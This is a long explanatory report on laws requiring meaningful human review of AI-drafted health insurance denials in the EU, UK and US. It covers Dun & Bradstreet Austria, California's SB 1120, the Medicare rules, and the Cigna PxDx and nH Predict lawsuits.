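Timing is the weak point. The insurer must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the patient's request is complex or she has made several, provided it tells her about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. The extra days she asked for run from day 14 to day 20. If she complains on day 14, a reply on day 44 could still meet the one-month limit, and an extension could take the case past day 100. The draft guidance does tell organisations that are designing a way for people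 to make representations to consider how far those people can reverse or reduce the effects in time. An insurer that took this seriously would answer her within a day or two. But the guidance sets no such deadline, and if the review succeeds after she has gone home, she will still have missed the week of therapy.

### Reasons a person can answer

To use the second review well, the patient needs to know why her request was denied. If the letter says only that she does not meet the criteria, she might never mention the fall, because she has no reason to think it matters.

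The CJEU addressed this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

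According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. It may help to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are at stake. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

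The ruling would help the stroke patient in two ways. First, an account of which data the insurer used could reveal an omission that the denial letter doesn't show. If the account mentions therapy notes and a discharge plan but no nursing notes, she or her doctor can see that the nursing notes are missing. Second, the insurer could tell her what would have changed the result, for instance that it would have kept paying if the file had shown a recent fall. The insurer could check this by rerunning the case with the fall added to the summary. She would then know which fact to send.

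The words "actually applied" may cause difficulty for insurers that use language models. A credit agency can usually list the factors in its score and explain how they affect it. A language model can write fluent reasons for a denial that do not describe how it reached its recommendation. The insurer can still disclose the policy it gave the model, the documents the model processed and the passages the model extracted. These probably explain the decision better than the reasons in the letter, though the CJEU has not ruled on a system of this kind.

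In Dun & Bradstreet, the explanation was due under the right of access, so a patient in the EU may have to ask for it. Under the UK draft guidance, the organisation has to explain the individual decision without waiting for a request, and a general description in a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should cover the factors that contributed to the decision, any profiling, and any influence from another organisation's data. The organisation should also tell people how to challenge the decision when it gives them the outcome.

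### Can the second reviewer use the model's draft?

The GDPR requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the decision. The patient is therefore entitled to a review by someone acting for the insurer, not by an independent outsider. Neither Article 22 nor the UK's Article 22C requires the reviewer to be a different person from the one who approved the draft.

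If software issued the denial by itself, there is no earlier reviewer to exclude. But an employee may have clicked "approve" without really assessing the case. The law treats that decision as solely automated, even though his name may be on it. If the complaint goes back to him, he has to decide whether he was wrong to approve the denial, and he has an obvious reason to conclude that he was not. He may well be the qualified reviewer with authority that the ICO's draft calls for. An insurer that wanted a credible review would choose someone else, but the current texts do not clearly require it to.

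They also leave open whether the second reviewer may see the original draft. There is good reason to show it, since the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was right and the patient's complaint will respond to the reasons in it. But a reviewer who starts with the draft may focus on whether the complaint disproves the denial instead of whether the patient can safely go home, as the insurer's criteria require. The ICO's requirement to provide the original facts at least means that the reviewer must receive more than the draft and its summary.

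Having the model draft the response to an appeal is more troubling. The insurer could give it the patient's letter and have it prepare a rejection for the reviewer to approve. If the model worked from its earlier summary, it might write that the records do not support her account of a fall, although page 96 does. The ICO's draft guidance does not clearly rule this out. The ICO asks human reviewers to "assess and review any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied", which could describe a person checking a reconsideration that software has produced. But the guidance also requires that intervention not be tokenistic. Read together, these passages probably allow a second model draft but require the reviewer to do more than click to approve it.

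UK law is more explicit about policing. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with "meaningful human involvement in the reconsideration". Anyone judging whether that involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the new decision. Article 22C has no equivalent, so an insurer could argue that Parliament chose not to set the same standard there. The patient could answer that the policing rule replaces the usual safeguards in special cases, and that Parliament can hardly have meant the ordinary right to human intervention to be weaker than its substitute. Her argument seems better, but the difference in wording gives the insurer's some support.

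She can also argue that a decision to reject her complaint and keep payment stopped may itself be a significant decision. If nobody was meaningfully involved in that rejection, it too would be solely automated, and the insurer would again need one of the narrow grounds for using health data. On this view, a second token review would create a new breach instead of satisfying the right to intervention. Ministers could settle the matter, since Article 22D lets them specify how organisations must provide the safeguards and which measures do not satisfy them.

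### When the insurer answers that the right does not apply

Many patients may never reach these questions, because the insurer will reply that a clinician made the decision. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. If the clinician worked through the file, the patient has already had the human assessment the safeguards are meant to provide, but if he approved the draft after two minutes, the insurer's reply is wrong and she has a legal right to human intervention.

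To challenge the reply, she needs to know what the clinician did. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about the person whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22. The Amsterdam court read the right to information about a decision's logic as applying only to solely automated decisions. She may therefore have to show that the decision about her was solely automated before she can get the information that would help her show it. She can complain to the regulator, which can demand the insurer's records, or go to court, where the insurer may struggle, as Uber did, to prove that a person was really involved. Neither is likely to help while she is still in hospital.

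The rules also give organisations a reason to classify decisions as human. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, notes that the basic prohibition in Article 22 gave organisations an incentive to keep their decisions outside it. The UK reform weakens that incentive for ordinary data but not for health data. For sensitive cases, the firm suggests considering whether meaningful involvement before the decision is the safest course. This is sound advice if the involvement is real, but a reviewer who clicks through drafts costs much less than a careful one and looks much the same from outside the company. An insurer could remove the problem by offering a second review to everyone whose denial began as a model's draft, regardless of how carefully the first reviewer worked.

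Shoosmiths also describes a general right to object to the use of personal data, which applies even when a decision is not solely automated. The right covers processing for a public task or an organisation's legitimate interests, so it is more useful against a council than against an insurer that handles claims under a contract. The organisation must stop the processing unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Someone has to consider the objection, but Shoosmiths accepts that this may mean reviewing the practice as a whole rather than the individual decision.

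In English law, people affected by a public body's decision can also argue that the decision-maker did not gather enough information. In the Tameside case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation, but had not established whether it could. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should also have to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

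Suppose the stroke patient goes home and asks her council for care, and an official signs a model's draft refusing it. On Huq's argument, she could ask whether the council had ever checked that the model's summaries include falls, without first having to prove that the official's involvement was nominal. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Showing that further checks would have been sensible is not enough. The duty to make inquiries also belongs to public law, so she could not ordinarily use it against a private insurer.

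## What do insurance rules require before a claim is denied?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so the duty to have a person decide a health claim comes mainly from insurance law. Insurance rules mostly restrict who may refuse care on medical grounds, and insurers may still let software approve a claim.

The stroke patient's protection depends on who pays for her care. At 74, she probably has Medicare, which follows federal rules. A younger patient who bought her own policy would rely on state law, and one insured through a large employer might get little help from either Medicare's rules or state law.

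### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120 has applied since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It covers decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient's condition calls for the care. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request, to make that decision. The clinician must make it by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendations, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

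California already allowed only licensed physicians and other qualified, licensed health care professionals to deny care on medical grounds, and SB 1120 adds rules for software. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. It may not "supplant" health care providers' decision-making, harm the patient directly or indirectly, or base its determination solely on group data, such as the average stay after a stroke. It must use the patient's medical history, the circumstances the provider describes, and other relevant information in the patient's record. The state can inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

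A model that drafts a denial for a doctor to sign probably doesn't break the ban on denying care. The act regulates what a tool may base its own "determination" on, which would make little sense if tools could make no determinations at all. But if the doctor approves the draft after spending two minutes on the letter, it is hard to see how he has reviewed and considered the patient's history, and a regulator could fairly conclude that the tool made the decision.

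Omitting the fall from the draft may also breach the act, however carefully the reviewer worked, because the nurse's note is relevant information in the record. The European tests of human involvement have no similar requirement, because they assess what the person did. The insurer would reply that the model processed page 96 but gave it no weight, and an inspector might struggle to prove otherwise.

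Two other duties in the same section of California law could help her more in practice. An insurer that denies a request must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If care has already begun, it cannot be stopped until the insurer has told the treating provider and the provider has agreed on a suitable care plan. Discussing that plan would give someone at the hospital a good chance to mention that she fell two nights ago.

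### What other states demand of the reviewer

At least fifteen states now have laws on AI in coverage decisions, though some take effect only in 2027. Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) uses a KFF map to list nine states that had enacted such laws as of April 2026: Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. The new laws in Alabama, Indiana, Utah and Washington had not yet taken effect. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the health insurance conference organiser RISE, adds Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia and Iowa. Minnesota's governor signed another such law in May.

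The table compares eight of them.

| State | Applies from | Who must decide a denial on medical grounds | What the software may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A competent licensed clinician who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Deny, delay or modify care |
| Texas | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | The AI act does not specify | Make a denial "wholly or partly" |
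| Washington | June 2026 | A licensed clinician who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Be the sole means of denial |
| Iowa | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Be the sole basis for a denial |
| Alabama | October 2026 | A clinician competent to evaluate the AI's conclusion | Rely on group data |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Supersede the peer's judgment |
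| Utah | January 2027 | Someone who knows the condition, or consults a specialist who does | Be the only source the reviewer relies on |
| Minnesota | Signed May 2026 | A licensed physician in the same or a closely related specialty | Issue a denial |

The least demanding rule is a ban on relying solely on AI. Nebraska has one, according to Mondaq, and so does Iowa, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The word "solely" also caused much trouble in the GDPR, though European regulators have said that a token gesture does not count. Neither summary of the state laws mentions a comparable test. On its own, a ban of this kind may require little more than a human signature.

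Most states go further and require a qualified clinician. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to make a denial based on medical necessity, KFF notes. Minnesota is stricter, requiring reviewers to hold a Minnesota licence and practise in the treating provider's specialty or a closely related one, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026). A rehabilitation specialist is more likely than a dermatologist to wonder whether a stroke patient has fallen, but he won't know that she has if he reads only a model's summary that omits the fall.

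Utah comes closest to requiring an independent assessment. Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), a reviewer who denies a request on medical grounds must generally exercise "independent medical judgment" and must not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include a model's. Arizona requires a health care provider to review the case independently before an insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Neither requirement makes clear whether a reviewer can be independent after reading a finished draft. An insurer will take "independent" to mean free to disagree with the draft, while a patient could argue that it means forming a view from the records.

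The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) had clearer wording. It would have let AI recommend a denial, but required a person to analyse the facts and the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system" and to check the accuracy of the system's output. A reviewer who only compared the letter with its cited therapy notes would have done the second task but not the first. The insurer would also have had to record who decided, when and on what basis. The reviewer needed authority to deny claims but did not have to be a clinician. The bill passed the House by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

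Disclosure rules, by contrast, give outsiders information without changing the review itself. Utah will require insurers to tell regulators, providers and patients if they use AI in reviewing requests. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) goes further by requiring larger insurers to report each year what percentage of their denials AI "aided". The reporting section doesn't define "aided", so a denial might count the same whether a model sorted the incoming faxes or wrote the whole letter.

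### How far can a model go in Texas?

The Texas law looks like the strictest. It forbids reviewers to use an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a denial on medical grounds, and it defines automated systems to include those that suggest or recommend decisions. A model that recommends denial and writes the reasons has arguably made part of the decision.

The bill's history supports the insurer, though. An earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have banned using a system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. That would have ruled out drafted denials. The final act keeps only the verb "make" and allows AI for "administrative support". Insurers can argue that lawmakers considered a ban on recommendations and dropped it. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement to tell patients whether AI was used anywhere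 in the claims process.

A court could still find that a reviewer who approves every draft has let the system make the decisions. The act lets the state insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of these systems at any time, so the commissioner could look for such a pattern without waiting for a complaint.

### No rule on what the reviewer sees first

The California, Texas, Alabama and Utah texts and Washington's rules on prior authorisation do not require a reviewer to look at the file before the draft. Florida's bill did not set an order either, although doing so would have been sensible given that it called for a separate analysis. None of them sets a minimum time for a review.

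The time limits in these rules are maximums. California generally allows five business days for a decision, or 72 hours when delay could seriously harm the patient. Utah will allow seven days for ordinary requests, and Washington will allow three for those that arrive electronically. Patients benefit from quick answers, but an insurer with too few clinicians can meet a deadline by giving each file less attention. Utah will also make insurers report the average and median time from request to decision. These figures measure how long patients wait, and a file may spend most of that time in a queue.

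Washington does address the problem of reviews that come too late. If an insurer ends a patient's care because it no longer considers the care necessary, and she seeks an independent review, the insurer must continue the care, if she asks, until the reviewer decides. In urgent cases, the reviewer has 72 hours to decide. The stroke patient could stay in the rehabilitation hospital during the dispute, though she might have to pay for the extra days if she lost.

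Enforcement also varies. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) is unusual in requiring that the clinician be able to evaluate the AI's conclusion as well as the patient's condition. But it lets an insurer satisfy its main duties through an attestation by a company representative, who may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside suppliers. Uber's written protocol was not enough in Amsterdam to prove that anyone had really reviewed a case, but a similar document could support the attestation in Alabama, at least until the regulator had reason to suspect a violation. Fines are limited to $5,000 and apply only to repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, although the regulator can also suspend an insurer's authority to operate.

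### Employer plans and the federal push against state laws

Many people with private insurance cannot use these laws. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Most workers with employer coverage are in these self-insured plans. A federal law, ERISA, exempts the plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF expects it to override state AI laws on claims review too.

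ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but no federal guidance explains what that means when a model has drafted the decision. Monahan (2026) writes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that the law offers patients "notoriously limited remedies". Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorisation denials that involve clinical questions, but the pledge was voluntary, so it doesn't fill the gap in the law.

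The Trump administration wants Congress to override many of the state AI laws that do apply. KFF reports that Republicans in Congress failed in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and that an executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also describes a 2026 policy framework that asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with a national standard but would let states keep their general consumer protection laws. Rules like SB 1120 regulate both AI and the ordinary business of insurance, so whether they survived would depend on how Congress classified them.

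Congress has not passed such a standard, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws remain in force. Insurers, which can face more than a dozen different sets of rules, want that to change. An industry representative told KFF Health News that they need a "consistent, national approach".

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans mostly a fixed monthly amount per member, so a plan has a financial reason to avoid paying for seven more days in hospital. Since 2024, federal rules have governed how these plans decide medical necessity. According to KFF, a plan cannot use an algorithm that ignores the individual patient's circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial on medical grounds.

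In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance to plans on a situation almost identical to the stroke patient's. Plans may use software to predict how long someone will need care after a hospital stay, but they may not end that care based on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient's condition before sending notice that care will end.

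That guidance fits a tool that forecasts discharge on day 14 from the records of thousands of other patients. It fits a language model less well, because the model uses her own file. Its draft appears to be based on her individual circumstances, but it omits the one that matters, her recent fall. State bans on relying on group data have the same weakness. If she is in a Medicare Advantage plan, her best argument is that the reassessment did not assess her current condition, because it missed her fall two days earlier.

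CMS has not tightened the rule since. RISE reports that the agency declined to add further AI safeguards for 2026 and left the subject to future rulemaking. Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, has a simpler requirement for its managed care plans. KFF explains that "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny care, but that the rules do not directly address AI.

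### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has required little prior authorisation. The WISeR pilot adds more for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The list does not include stays in rehabilitation hospitals, so the pilot would not apply to the stroke patient's claim.

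CMS hired technology companies to run the reviews. If a company's software indicates that a request meets Medicare's coverage rules, the company can approve it. If the software indicates that the request does not meet them, CMS requires a licensed clinician to decide. A provider can resubmit a refused request, or deliver the service anyway and bill for it. If the provider bills for it, Medicare's regular payment contractor will deny the claim, which can then be appealed through the normal process.

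The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, and CMS adjusts that share for the quality of their work. The clinician who checks the software's recommendation therefore works for a business that earns more when Medicare pays for less care. This does not mean the clinician will approve bad refusals, and part of the quality adjustment is meant to discourage them. But the Spanish regulator's test of meaningful involvement includes independence, and few arrangements put a reviewer's independence under more pressure.

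Early reports on the trial are negative. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes doctors and patients who call it "horrendous" and full of red tape. These complaints could reflect overloaded offices as much as careless reviews. Outsiders cannot easily check because, as KFF notes, information about the companies' tools is so scarce that people have gone to court to get it.

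### Europe's AI Act and the gap for claims

The EU's AI Act has a more explicit rule on human oversight than any of these American laws, but it probably does not cover most private insurance claims. Article 14 requires developers of systems that the act classes as high-risk to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

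Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a reviewer can understand the bias well and still have only twelve minutes to read 140 pages. The article does not require insurers to withhold the draft until the reviewer has read the file, or to limit the reviewer's caseload.

The act's high-risk list includes systems for "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance. Insurers do these when deciding whether to insure someone and at what premium. A model that drafts a decision on an existing customer's claim does neither, so it falls outside the list on the ordinary meaning of the words. This could change if the insurer also used the model's assessment of the customer's health to set her next premium.

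The rule is broader for public bodies, because the list includes systems they use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits and services, expressly including healthcare. A public health fund that used a model to draft the stroke patient's denial could well come under Article 14, while a private insurer using the same model for the same decision would not. She seems to need the protection just as much when the insurer is private.

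The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. The postponement is separate from the proposed rewording of Article 22, and the GDPR's tests of human involvement apply to claims in the meantime.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, addressed part of the gap in August 2025. Its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, a group that would include most claims tools. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, be able to explain outcomes and maintain human oversight, with stronger measures where the risk to customers is greater. The opinion guides national supervisors in applying existing insurance law and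 creates no new duties. A supervisor could use it to ask how an insurer checks its drafts, but a patient could not rely on it to overturn a denial.

### What model developers require

Insurers that use a commercial language model also accept the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. Anthropic's stricter policy lists claims processing and coverage decisions among its high-risk uses, and requires a qualified professional to review the content or decision before it becomes final. A revision in September 2025 limited these requirements to uses where the model's output reaches consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. A denial letter reaches a consumer, but an insurer might argue that the draft goes only to its own staff.

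Neither policy specifies how thorough the review must be. Both are contracts between the developer and its customer, so the stroke patient could not ordinarily enforce them. The developer could cut off an insurer that broke the rules, but it normally cannot see what happens after the model returns a draft, so it depends on the insurer to report honestly whether anyone reviewed it.

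## What is known about how insurers' reviewers have worked?

Outsiders know about insurers' review work mainly from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits. The best-documented cases involve three large US insurers, Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, and software older and simpler than a language model. At Cigna, doctors signed off on denials that a computer had picked out. At UnitedHealth and Humana, the dispute is over a forecast of how long each patient would need care.

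### Denials in batches at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it accepted each one. If the diagnosis on a claim was not one that Cigna accepted for the procedure, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who review claims for the company. According to the former staff, the medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One of the former staff said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

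Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would be about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Cigna counted these cases itself and sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard.

The figures cover only denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims went through PxDx and were approved, so nobody can calculate a denial rate. The figures also depend partly on former Cigna doctors, who told the reporters that the numbers in the spreadsheet's "PxDx" column were denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures.

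Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system approves claims automatically when the diagnosis codes are correct. When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said this was "incorrect" but would not explain how. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they cannot stop anyone from getting care. That is a fair distinction from denying further days in hospital, though the patient may still have to pay the bill.

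Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, largely agreed with the critics about how it worked. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, and defended this as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, since manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. On his account, the signature was a rubber stamp, because a doctor who saw only a batch of mismatched codes could not tell if one of the denials was wrong.

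Cigna's own estimates suggest why it did not want its doctors to open the files. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. If both estimates are about right, reviewing these claims in the ordinary way would have cost more than denying them saved.

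Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it, but Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably could not have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and decided in his favour, seven months after the test.

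The second refusal is in some ways more worrying than the first, because it referred to van Terheyden's own records and so looked like an individual assessment, yet its reasoning was still absurd. An insurer could give every reviewer more time and still get decisions like that one. Debby Day's work at Cigna was different again. She decided individual files, and she complained that her bosses pressed her to go too fast. PxDx and its 1.2-second figure therefore do not represent all review at Cigna.

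### The lawsuit over PxDx

Customers in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, the customers accuse Cigna of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

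Some of the people who sued Cigna may have been wrong about what happened to their claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of them had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The ruling helps Cigna, but it also suggests how little patients can tell about the way their claims were reviewed. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature and a medical reason, and he had never heard of PxDx when he received it.

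The case is still going on. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which the two sides filed on 12 August 2026, removed only Abbas and his individual claims. Two named plaintiffs remain, along with the class of customers they hope to represent. Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, lists an "order of dismissal" on 13 August, which could be mistaken for the end of the whole case.

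Eleven days after that order, both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that they were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx suit in Connecticut. They proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's reply. The court's earlier schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. No court has decided whether a signature on a PxDx batch counts as a review.

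### A forecast of when care should end

UnitedHealth and Humana have both used naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays and that a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and where they will probably go afterwards. According to Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, the tool draws on a database of about six million patients (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

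Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 and Humana a month later. Carol Clemens, the nursing facility patient in Ziegler's article, is one of the plaintiffs against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs say that the insurers decided when to stop payment based on the forecast rather than the patient's condition.

The fullest account from the insurer's side is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) deal with patients and facilities and can approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at naviHealth. Only the directors can deny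 care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict".

UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the forecast to help them arrange home care or safety equipment before discharge. They also use it to help set the dates on which they will ask whether a stay should continue, though the company says coordinators make the final choice of date. Coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023.

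Even if all of this is accurate, the forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose nH Predict expects a patient to leave on day 14 and the coordinator schedules a review for that day. A physician may then examine her case carefully and without bias, but the question of stopping payment comes up that day because of the forecast. With a longer forecast, it would have come up later. UnitedHealth's statement also covers only whether reviewers rely on the forecast, not whether they see it, so it does not rule out anchoring.

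Humana also firmly denies the allegations, calling them "categorically false" in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025). The company says that physicians make every decision to deny care after a hospital stay, individually and solely on Medicare's criteria, and that nobody used nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs say in the same document that naviHealth forces its nurses and physicians to follow the tool's figure exactly. The accounts conflict, and no court has heard the evidence that would settle the matter.

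### The 1% target

The allegation that bears most directly on the reviewers' freedom is that naviHealth set staff a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days. According to Potter, the target appears in internal company documents first reported by the health news site STAT. Staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Over 50 such patients, it would allow a total difference of ten days in either direction. A coordinator who let one patient stay seven days longer than forecast would use up most of that allowance. She would still have full authority to approve the extra days, but to meet the target she would have to balance long stays with shorter ones for other patients, who would not know that this was the reason.

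UnitedHealth's two-stage process offers less protection against this than it seems to, because the physicians see only the cases that coordinators send them. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target might refer more patients for possible denial, or describe their progress more favourably in the notes. Even a conscientious physician would then base decisions on those referrals and notes. Whether this happened is unknown. The documents reportedly show that there was a target, but not that coordinators changed their decisions to meet it.

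Lawsuits should now produce some of the missing evidence. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how its care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers the design of nH Predict, including whether its makers meant it to "supplant physician decision-making", and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data or source code. In the Humana case, three former naviHealth employees began producing documents in May 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2026).

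The same court order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the best public sign that something changed, but it doesn't show that the forecast was responsible, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time. Stricter reviewers alone could have produced the same increase. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is weaker evidence still. It comes from the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they say only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

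### What the courts will and won't decide

The UnitedHealth case is now narrower than its publicity suggests. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The magistrate judge expressly left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

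That question resembles the European one about solely automated decisions, and it has the same weakness. If the evidence showed that physicians signed every denial but usually followed the forecast, the court would have to decide whether they had "made" the decisions. Its answer would interest other insurers that use drafts, but it would still be an interpretation of one company's documents, which the company could rewrite.

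On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the claims and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no judgment and no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Four claims survive against Humana, for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for a class action, Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond, and the plaintiffs until 13 April to reply. A decision on that request is therefore unlikely before spring 2027, and a trial would come later.

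### The inspector general's findings of June 2026

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on Medicare Advantage plans that refuse care after a hospital stay. People sometimes read the reports together with the nH Predict lawsuits, partly because UnitedHealth and Humana appear in both the reports and the lawsuits.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers admission to long-term acute care hospitals, which treat people with complex needs, and to rehabilitation facilities. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, according to KFF (2026), and 54% of requests for rehabilitation facilities in June 2024, according to HealthDay (2026). UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health had some of the highest denial rates among the 19 insurers examined.

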